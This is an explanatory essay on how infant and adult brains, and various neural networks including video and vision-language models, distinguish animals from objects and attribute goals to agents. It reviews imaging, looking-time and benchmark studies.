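A mug shaped like a cow looks like an animal but has no mind or goals. In 2019 Stefania Bracci and her colleagues scanned people looking at pictures of nine animals, nine ordinary objects and nine objects made to resemble animals. In one task people judged whether each picture showed a living animal, and in the other whether it looked like an animal. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

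The front part of ventral temporal cortex grouped the lookalikes with the animals, whatever task people were doing. Even when they were judging whether the cow-shaped mug was alive, this region responded to it much as it did to a real cow. Two neural networks trained to recognise objects instead grouped the lookalikes with the ordinary objects.

*The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* (Chen, Leys and colleagues, 2023) used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, to find out when this happens. The brain's first response to a lookalike was very similar to its response to an animal. Activity that reflected what the object really was came later and was weaker.

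These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ventral cortex sorts things by whether they are agents. The agency ratings of Thorat and colleagues might still help explain differences among real animals, but ventral cortex seems to respond to anything shaped like an animal much as it does to animate things. The brain as a whole does distinguish such objects from animals, since participants had no difficulty understanding what a mug is.

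### Babies in the scanner

Until recently, nobody knew whether young babies' brains make the same division, because babies rarely lie still in a scanner while awake. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned 130 two-month-olds and invited them back at nine months. After excluding recordings with too much head movement, they had data from 101 babies at two months and 44 at nine months, which they compared with data from 17 adults.

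The babies heard nursery rhymes while pictures grew larger in front of them for three seconds each. There were three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, squirrels, towels, fences and trees. The researchers left out human faces, for which the brain probably has specialised mechanisms. They compared the patterns in ventral cortex with an animacy model and with a model that separated large inanimate objects from small ones. They controlled for four visual features of the pictures: size, elongation, colour and compactness. The table gives the correlations as a proportion of the highest value that the noise in each group's data allowed:

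| Age | Number of participants | Animate or inanimate | Large or small object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 101 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 9 months | 44 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Adults | 17 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The division by animacy was already present at two months (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.23), though much weaker than in adults. Most of the increase came before nine months. The results held in a smaller sample of babies who had moved less and had not needed neonatal intensive care.

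The babies' brains also grouped a rubber duck with the animals, as adults' brains did, so O'Doherty and colleagues counted it as animate. They counted trees as inanimate. The division is therefore between things that look like animals and everything else, not between living and lifeless things. The duck is only one object, but it suggests that two-month-olds' brains may already group objects by what they look like rather than what they are, as adults' brains did with the cow-shaped mug.

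The researchers controlled for only four visual features, so some of the correlation of 0.20 could reflect simpler features that they did not measure. Curved contours, for example, are more common in animals than in furniture, and texture might also help to separate the two. The data are also averages over many babies. A baby's patterns at two months were no more similar to its own patterns at nine months than to another baby's, probably because data from one baby are so noisy.

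Lateral occipital cortex, an area on the side of the brain, showed no division by animacy at two or nine months, although it shows one in adults. The scanner signal there was about as good as in early visual cortex, so poor recording probably doesn't explain the result. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that visual categories do not develop step by step along the visual pathway, from simple features to complex ones.

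### Two months of looking

O'Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that two-month-olds have had time to learn, and ask whether babies learn the division quickly or whether the brain can already distinguish categories at birth. The researchers doubt that experience explains everything, because babies of this age have poor colour vision and see little detail. They suggest that an inborn responsiveness to categories may work together with learning.

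People blind from birth could provide another test, but the studies that O'Doherty and colleagues cite concern faces. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that a region of ventral cortex can become selective for faces without visual experience. Michael Arcaro and colleagues found in 2017 that monkeys have to see faces to develop such regions. If the ventral cortex of blind people also separated animals from objects, that would show that the division doesn't require sight, but it could still be learned, because blind people learn about animals through touch, sound and language.

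The youngest infants in the study by Spriet and colleagues were four months old. CNRS's summary of the study, *What lies behind a baby's eyes*, therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that humans are born with a neural organisation predisposed to represent categories that matter for survival.

### When the division guides behaviour

Spriet and colleagues studied when the division begins to affect what infants look at. They showed pairs of pictures to infants of 4, 10 and 19 months and measured how unevenly each infant divided its looking between the two. They assumed that infants divide their looking more evenly between pictures they see as similar. The differences in looking time for all the pairs form a table like those made from brain scans.

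At 10 months, the infants' looking reflected the division between animate and inanimate. By 19 months it also reflected finer categories, such as human and nonhuman, and infants looked longer at animate things than at inanimate ones (2.1 seconds against 1.6). At four months, conspicuous features of the pictures guided looking instead. But when all the objects took up the same area on the screen, four-month-olds' looking reflected the division too. They could evidently tell animals from objects, but larger pictures had distracted them from the difference.

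EEG also gives evidence of this division from four months. In *The Development of Global-Level Categorization*, Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen (2024) showed 69 infants, aged 4, 7 and 11 months, six pictures a second. Every fifth picture came from the other category, for example a living thing after four non-living ones, so a brain that distinguishes the categories should produce a signal 1.2 times a second. The infants produced this signal. It was weaker (0.09 microvolts against 0.32) when the researchers scrambled the pictures, which kept simple features but destroyed the shapes.

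The signal was significant in only 6 of the 24 four-month-olds individually, so the evidence at that age depends on the group average. Peykarjou and colleagues found no clear change between 4 and 11 months, whereas O'Doherty and colleagues found a large one between 2 and 9 months. The EEG groups may have been too small to reveal such a change.

*The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (Yan, Tung and colleagues, 2024), another EEG study, found that responses to visual categories emerge later. Infants saw pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars, matched for brightness and other simple properties. Infants' brains first responded reliably to faces at four to six months, and to limbs and corridors at six to eight months. Yan and colleagues conclude that infants learn visual categories. However, their youngest group had only 17 babies, and they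 did not compare animals with objects.

How long the babies saw each picture may also explain some of the disagreement. Yan and colleagues showed each picture for less than a quarter of a second, while O'Doherty's babies had three seconds. *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life*, a conference abstract, estimates that nine-month-olds process categories about three times as fast as four-month-olds. In *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026) suggest that much of the visual system is in place early, possibly at birth, but that signals travel too slowly through an immature brain to be combined well. If so, a young baby might be able to recognise an animal, but only if it stays in view long enough.

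### Networks that learned from photographs

If the division were too hard to learn from experience, networks without an inborn concept of animal should not show it. O'Doherty and colleagues compared the babies' brains with three versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The untrained version had random connections. The supervised version was trained to name the objects in labelled photographs. The self-supervised version was trained without labels to give similar responses to altered copies of the same photograph.

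Both trained versions matched ventral cortex better than the untrained one, even in two-month-olds. The match was closest in the networks' later layers, which respond to complex features. Some layers of the self-supervised version matched babies better than adults, which makes sense because babies also learn without labels. The features that separate categories in a baby's brain can therefore be learned from the statistics of pictures.

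This shows that the division can be learned, but not that babies learn it. *Deep Neural Network Models of Infant Visual Cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, notes that infants see tens of thousands of times fewer images than such a network is trained on. The researchers had expected a less trained network to fit the infant data better, but it did not. That could mean that babies learn much more efficiently than AlexNet, or that they have more built in from the start. The earlier report also compared the brain data with a model of word meanings, which matched ventral cortex at nine months but not at two. The division between animals and objects at two months therefore probably has little to do with the word meanings babies learn later.

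The photographs also overrepresent animals. According to Duyck and colleagues, about 40% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, the standard training set, show animals. A camera fixed to a lamp post would record animals far less often. People took the ImageNet pictures and chose which to include, so a network trained on them learns from things that already interest people.

Other networks give similar results. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, tested a self-supervised network on 50 kinds of object it had never seen. When they grouped the kinds by how easily the network confused them with one another, the groups rarely mixed artefacts with natural objects. But natural objects include plants, so the split is not quite a division by animacy.

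In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) asks whether brains and neural networks represent changes between pictures in the same way. For example, going from a picture of a hammer to a picture of a dog increases animacy, and it changes both brain activity and the network's activity. If the two systems represent animacy in the same way, translating the change in brain activity into the network's terms should give the change in the network's activity. Kamitani's score is the size of the mismatch divided by the mismatch after shuffling the data, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance.

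In data from five people and three networks, animacy had the best score of the six main properties tested, at 0.39 (lower is better). The other five ranged from 0.52 for texture to 0.72 for real-world size. Animacy ranked first in all five people, and agreement was closest between the higher visual areas and the networks' later layers. Abstractness alone doesn't explain this, because another abstract property, whether people can hold or ride an object, scored worse, at about 0.73. Kamitani chose in advance to test animacy, so the study shows that brains and networks share the distinction, but not that it would stand out in a network if no one had looked for it.

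### Where brains and networks disagree

The agreement breaks down for the lookalikes. Duyck and colleagues tried to find out what it would take for a network to group a cow-shaped mug with cows. They tested AlexNet with several kinds of training, as well as CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. The test set had 33 animals, 33 lookalikes and 33 ordinary objects. In the table, 1 is the average distance between any two pictures in that network, and a smaller figure means a closer grouping:

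| Network | Lookalikes to animals | Lookalikes to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on labelled photographs | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Extra training on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Extra training on faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Training that favours shape over texture | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Training on categories common in daily life | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Standard training, with feedback connections added | 1.21 | 0.73 |
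| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Extra training with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |

Only the last network grouped lookalikes with animals, as people's brains do. It also matched the front of ventral temporal cortex best, with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the standard network. CLIP placed the lookalikes exactly in between animals and objects. Training a network to distinguish animals from objects made it less like the brain in this respect, because it became better at classifying a mug that looks like an animal as a mug.

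Duyck and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that children learn to treat lookalikes as animals. Many children see cuddly toys and picture-book cows long before they see a real cow, and adults call the toys and pictures by animals' names. The rubber duck is hard to explain by names, since two-month-olds understand no words. They could have learned from seeing toys, but they have had little time to do so.

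The alternative is an evolved bias towards false alarms, and Duyck and colleagues say their results fit this equally well. They suggest testing it with networks that are penalized more for some errors than for others. If a network that had never seen lookalikes began to group them with animals once it was heavily penalized for missing an animal, the false-alarm explanation would look much stronger.

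The disagreement also matters for whether the category is natural. Brains and networks both separate ordinary animals from ordinary objects, which probably differ in so many ways that any system that learns well from pictures would separate them. But they classify a toy duck differently, and how a learner classifies it seems to depend on the learner's history or needs.

### Why an animal-like look is not agency

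A network can sort photographs into animals and objects without predicting what either will do. It was trained only on still pictures, which don't show anything reaching a goal or going around an obstacle. The animal category also leaves out some agents and includes some things that aren't agents. Infants treat the plain box as an agent once it varies its route, but any of these networks would group it with the objects, and a baby's brain might group a stuffed rabbit with the animals.

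Some evidence does connect ventral cortex with how things behave. Thorat and colleagues cite three studies, published between 2002 and 2007, in which simple shapes produced responses in ventral cortex like those to animals when the shapes' movements suggested agency. The shapes did not look like animals, so their appearance cannot explain the responses. But the volunteers may have first recognised the movements as a chase or a fight, and that recognition could then have influenced visual cortex.

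By seven months, infants have also learned to expect things that look like animals to move like animals. This expectation is about animacy rather than goals. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, 35 infants saw pairs such as a dog and a truck, and then a shadow moving behind a screen in either an animal-like or a mechanical way. They looked longer when the object that appeared afterwards did not fit the movement.

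A more direct test would combine the two methods. Experimenters could show infants a box that chooses between two objects and an otherwise identical box of another colour that always makes the same movement, then scan the infants while they look at still pictures of both. If the first box now produced a more animal-like pattern, ventral cortex would be encoding what the box had done as well as how it looks. A network trained only on photographs could not pass this test, because its training data include no footage of anything acting, but one trained on video might.

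## Whether machines trained to predict come to expect what infants expect

Videos, unlike photographs, show things reaching goals, and researchers can test what a network trained on video expects much as psychologists test infants. So far researchers have shown that a network trained only to predict can come to share some of infants' expectations about objects, but they have not shown the same for agents.

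### Prediction error as surprise

Researchers measure a network's prediction error in place of an infant's looking time. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to V-JEPA, a video network developed at Meta. One part of V-JEPA turns video frames into lists of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers for a hidden portion of the video. Training makes these predictions more accurate, without using any labels for what the videos show.

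To test the network, the researchers play it the start of a new video and compare its guess about the next frames with what follows:

surprise = sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the network predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for the moment when it should come out. If the ball comes out and the actual numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the surprise is the sum of the differences, 0.2. If the ball has vanished and the numbers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the surprise is 1.6. The score is the percentage of scenes in which the impossible version produces more surprise than the possible one, so guessing would score 50%.

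V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which tests whether objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, and untrained copies of the network scored near chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can come to understand intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. But the training replayed those hours about 2,000 times, which an infant can't do with its own experience.

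The network was much better at predicting what happens to a single object than how objects affect one another. It was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. It may also struggle to attribute goals, because judging whether a detour is necessary requires relating a moving object to both an obstacle and a destination.

Even the results on single objects may be fragile. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) notes that V-JEPA networks have done less well on *IntPhys 2* (2025), which has more complex scenes and a moving camera. Xu and Cai also checked whether the extra prediction error arises where and when the impossible event happens. For one partly trained network, the error over the whole picture and the error where the event happened gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs of videos, so a network can pass this kind of test for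 the wrong reason.

Networks that generate video have a different weakness. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them the first frames of two nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and one just past that point. The best generator got both outcomes right in 18.3% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. This rose to 73.7% when the prompt included the correct outcome, so the generator could usually draw the right ending but couldn't predict which ending was right.

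### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

None of those tests involved agents. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted the classic infant experiments so that babies and machines could take the same test. The agents are simple shapes without eyes or limbs that move around a grid seen from above. The observer watches eight short videos in which an agent behaves consistently, then sees two different endings.

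Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, showed these videos to 58 eleven-month-olds over Zoom. Many did several of the six tasks, which gave 288 responses.

| Task | The eight videos | Ending that should be more surprising | What infants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent keeps going to one of two objects | The objects swap places and it goes to the other one | Looked longer (p = 0.049) |
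| Multi-agent | The same, but the objects' positions vary | This agent goes to the other object, compared with a new agent doing so | Tended to look longer at the new agent (p = 0.071) |
| Inaccessible goal | The same, with varying positions | It goes to the other object although it could reach its usual one | No difference (p = 0.891) |
| Efficient agent | The agent goes around obstacles to an object | It makes a needless detour | Looked longer (p = 0.008) |
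| Inefficient agent | The agent takes the same paths with no obstacles | Neither ending | No reliable difference (p = 0.119) |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | It fetches the key when the barrier is gone or blocks nothing | No difference (p = 0.853) |

The infants tested by Stojnic and colleagues looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the five tasks that had one, and one of those results only just reached significance. Across all six tasks together, they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected endings (p = 0.133). Stojnic and colleagues are therefore generous in calling the infants' understanding comprehensive. The failures have plausible explanations. For example, a shape that appears for the first time is interesting in itself, and the infants had no experience with the key. Still, a machine that passed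 every task would match the predictions of the theory of infant cognition more closely than it would match these infants.

The researchers gave the same videos to three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame. The researchers measured each network's surprise as its largest prediction error on any frame. The benchmark supplies 28,000 training episodes that introduce the elements of the tests separately. In some, an agent moves around barriers to reach a single object. In others, it chooses between two objects right beside it. To pass the tests, a network has to combine what it learned from these episodes.

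The networks did not attribute goals to the agent as the infants seemed to. After the objects had swapped places, the networks' predictions were less accurate when the agent went to its usual object than when it went to its usual place. In the earlier study by Gandhi and colleagues, two of the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whichever one it had chosen before.

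The networks did better on efficiency. Like the infants, they expected a direct path more than a needless detour. But the training episodes had shown thousands of agents taking efficient paths around barriers, so the networks might only have learned how these particular shapes move. Gandhi and colleagues found that networks tended to expect efficiency even from agents that had always been inefficient, whereas Stojnic and colleagues found that the networks expected such agents to stay inefficient.

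We can now infer little from these results about what today's networks could learn. The networks were small and had learned about agents only from cartoons, while the infants had been watching people for eleven months. Researchers later tried transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on the same benchmark. In 2024 *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* added harder tasks with several agents, and neural networks had trouble with those too. The large video and multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published scores on BIB or on *AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark that also tests whether a model can infer hidden obstacles and weigh the value of a goal against the effort of reaching it.

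### Models with planning built in

Other researchers have solved BIB by programming the concept of an agent into the model. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning, which infers goals from actions. The model assumes that each agent has its own preferences among objects and degree of efficiency, and it estimates both from the eight videos.

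The model estimates an agent's preference roughly by counting its visits to each object. If the counts for two objects each start at one, then after eight visits to the same object, the model gives that object a 9 in 10 chance of being the next goal. For a new agent, the chance starts again at 1 in 2, and if walls surround the preferred object, the model rules it out, so three of the six tasks need no separate rules.

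For efficiency, the model assumes that

probability of a move ∝ exp(−β × total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that move)

where β is how efficient the agent is. Suppose a direct route costs 6 and a detour costs 8. An agent with β = 1 starts on the direct route 88% of the time, while one with β = 0 chooses at random. A detour is therefore about four times as likely from the random agent, and three detours make the odds about 74 to 1 that the agent is random. A fourth detour would then be no surprise, but the same detour from an agent that had always been efficient would be.

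The table compares the model with the three networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested. Each score is how often the model or network rated the unexpected ending as more surprising. Chance is 50%.

| What the task requires | Three networks | Planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the agent to go to the same object | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Not expecting a new agent to share the preference | 48–50% | 99.2% |
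| Allowing for a goal the agent cannot reach | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| Expecting a direct path once the obstacle no longer requires the old one | 93–99% | 94.9% |
| Expecting efficiency only from agents that have been efficient | 50–74% | 96.6% |
| Expecting the agent to fetch the key only when a barrier blocks the object | 47–63% | 99.7% |

Ying and colleagues added a physics engine, because people also use their knowledge of how things move to interpret what agents do. Their model, SIMPLE, processes films of two shapes that push objects, block each other or cooperate. It estimates each shape's goal, strength and attitude to the other shape, then simulates what would happen if the estimates were right. It revises the estimates where the simulation differs most from the film.

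People who watched 100 of these films identified the goals 78% of the time and the relationships 89% of the time. SIMPLE's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while every other model's correlations were below 0.6. The other models included a version without physics, a network trained on similar films, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model that takes both pictures and text. When two shapes pulled one object in different directions, the trained network often misclassified the conflict as cooperation. SIMPLE also made many errors on these films, identifying 59% of the goals correctly, compared with 76% for people.

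The success of both models is good evidence that the concept is useful. A model that assumes agents have goals and choose efficient routes can learn one agent's preference from eight videos, which the networks could not do after training on thousands. But the programmers supplied those assumptions, so the models' success doesn't show whether a learner would discover them. The programmers also gave the BIB model the positions of the shapes and specified which one was the agent, information an infant has to work out. The same problem arises on AGENT, where a planning model beat a neural network in almost every condition but needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene and built-in knowledge of physics.

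### Giving a network the concepts

A learner might not need a complete planning system if it had a simpler concept to start from. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) measured how much such a concept would help. They made sequences of pictures based on Woodward's experiment with the swapped toys. Animate actors, such as girls and dogs, always followed the object they had gone to before, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, always went back to the same place. Of two otherwise identical networks, only one received the label "animate" or "non-animate" with each actor.

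| Task | With the concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, 320 training examples | 100% | about 80% |
| Familiar actors, 1,280 training examples | 100% | 87% |
| New actors | 100% | 65% |
| Familiar actors, with the goal supplied instead of animacy | 100% | about 82% |

The gain is large, but the design nearly guarantees it. In these sequences, animacy completely determines where the actor goes, so the label supplies the information that the network without it has to learn. Labeling the cake as the girl's goal helps even more directly.

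Another experiment is more informative because both networks' input showed whether the actor moved by itself. One network first learned to use this movement to classify actors as animate or inanimate, then learned to predict where they would go. The other had to learn everything at once. The first predicted almost perfectly after training on 320 classification examples and 640 prediction examples. The second reached about 60% accuracy with 640 examples and 85% with its largest training set. This supports the idea that a simple motion detector can make later learning easier, although here the researchers labeled which actors were animate. It also suggests that a network without this earlier training can learn the distinction gradually with enough examples.

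### What vision-language models see in moving shapes

Large vision-language models have had far more examples. Treger and Ullman gave eight of them a similar test, along with 200 adults. Each video showed either an animate actor moving to one of two objects or a lifeless thing that a pendulum had pushed there. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer had to choose between two pictures of what would happen next. The table gives the percentage of predictions that the actor would go to the same object as before:

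| Viewer | Animate actor | Pushed object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |

Treger and Ullman emphasise that most of the models predicted the animate actors' behaviour less well than people did. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of whether a model treats animate actors and pushed objects differently. By that measure, four of the models clearly distinguish them and the other four do not. Claude Opus 4.6 scored badly on animate actors because it usually predicted the old place, but it made that prediction much more often for pushed objects.

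The animate actors looked like people or animals, and a model could have learned from text that a dog is likely to want something. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue by using the animated triangles that other researchers had shown to monkeys and marmosets. Nine recent models described 12 films, and three other language models rated from 0 to 5 how much intention each description mentioned. The average rating was 0.92 for random movement, 1.97 for films in which a triangle pursued a goal, and 2.31 for films about states of mind.

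The models scored well below typical adults, who average 4.3, on the films about states of mind. They came much closer on the goal-directed films when the comparison also considered how well each description fitted the film. So the models seem worse at recognising that one triangle is coaxing or mocking another than at recognising a chase. Difficulty with coaxing and mocking is the less serious failure here, because an observer can have the concept "agent" without attributing mental states.

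Zhang and colleagues gave the models 16 stills from each film, roughly one every 1.25 seconds, arranged in a grid, so the models did not see the triangles move. Much of what makes a movement look playful or hesitant would be lost between frames. Even with video, perception may be part of the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) reports that almost all of 15 models were close to random at telling one path of movement from another. A model that can't see which way a triangle went might fail to attribute a goal to the triangle even if the model has the concept.

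### Animacy in language models

Language models trained only on text also distinguish animate from inanimate things. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the parts of four small models that make this distinction. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". A model should favour words like "officer" after the first and words for inanimate causes after the second. The models got both sentences right in 45–50% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

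To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran a model on the second sentence but replaced some of its internal signals with those from the first. They then measured how far its preference moved towards animate words:

share restored = (preference after replacement − preference for the second sentence) ÷ (preference for the first sentence − preference for the second)

If the preference is +2 for the first sentence, −2 for the second and +1.4 after the replacement, the share restored is 3.4 ÷ 4, or 85%. In one model, replacing the signals on 1.74% of the internal connections was enough to reach 85%, while the other three needed 7–13%. Disabling the 20 most important connections removed nearly all of the effect in every model.

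This is stronger evidence than a correct answer, because it identifies signals that cause the model to favour animate words. But on other tests of animacy, in which both the sentences and the possible continuations changed, the connections that Punzo and colleagues had found gave the right answer only 5–52% of the time, while the complete models were right 84–94% of the time.

The category is also narrower than "agent". All the animate words in the main test referred to people, because the researchers wanted to contrast people who might do something with inanimate causes. The test therefore doesn't show that the models would group a detective with a spider or a self-steering box, or that they expect any of these to act efficiently.

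### Inheriting the human concept

Language and vision-language models learned from text by people who already had the concept of an agent. English speakers usually write "who" for a person and "which" for a rock, and stories often explain actions by what somebody wants. A model that predicts such text well has to learn the distinction between agents and other things, whether or not it would have found it by observing the world, just as it has to learn human conventions like the days of the week. Their success is therefore poor evidence that "agent" is a natural concept.

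Video without labels reduces this problem but does not remove it. V-JEPA's training videos show activities such as playing basketball, people handling objects, and tutorials on subjects such as cooking. People chose what to film, usually pointed the camera at whoever was doing something, and often stopped when the task was done. If a network learned from such videos to expect goal-directed action, these choices might be part of the reason.

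Simulated worlds can have the same fault. The shapes in BIB go to preferred objects by efficient routes because a programmer wrote rules that make them. A network that could predict them would have learned the programmer's idea of an agent.

### An experiment that would avoid the problem

A better experiment would train a network only to predict unlabelled video that people had not framed or edited. Fixed cameras at randomly chosen places in forests, ponds and grassland could run continuously, recording plenty of animals but also long periods when only leaves and water moved. Alternatively, the network could learn from a simulated world where creatures had evolved by surviving and reproducing, without a programmer giving them goals or a route planner.

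The researchers would then test the network on something it had never seen, such as a plain box that goes around a block to reach a ball. A second copy of the network would see the same movement with the block out of the way. As with infants, the important measure is a difference between two differences:

efficiency effect = (surprise at the detour − surprise at the straight path, after necessary detours) − (the same difference after needless detours)

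A network that has only learned to predict short paths should give a result near zero, because its error on the detour would be the same in both conditions. Researchers could use Xu and Cai's method to check whether the extra error arises where the box moves rather than in the background.

Researchers should also train another network on similar footage with everything that acts towards goals removed. If this network showed the same efficiency effect, the expectation would have to come from the network's design or the physics of moving things, not from watching agents. If the effect appeared only in networks that had seen animals, and did so across several kinds of network, that would be strong evidence that predicting the world is enough to arrive at something like the concept of an agent.

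A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have had too little training data or might lack the memory to connect one event with the next. V-JEPA, for example, processes clips of only three or four seconds, so it could not retain a whole series of trials like those in BIB.

Xu and Cai came closest so far by training a network on video from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months, drawn from a collection of about 868 hours. Nobody had framed these recordings to tell a story, but the researchers tested the network only on physics. Even a test with agents would address the slightly different question of whether a child's experience contains enough information to learn about goals. The children chose where to turn their heads, so if an inborn attraction to moving things helped guide them, the network would have benefited from it too.
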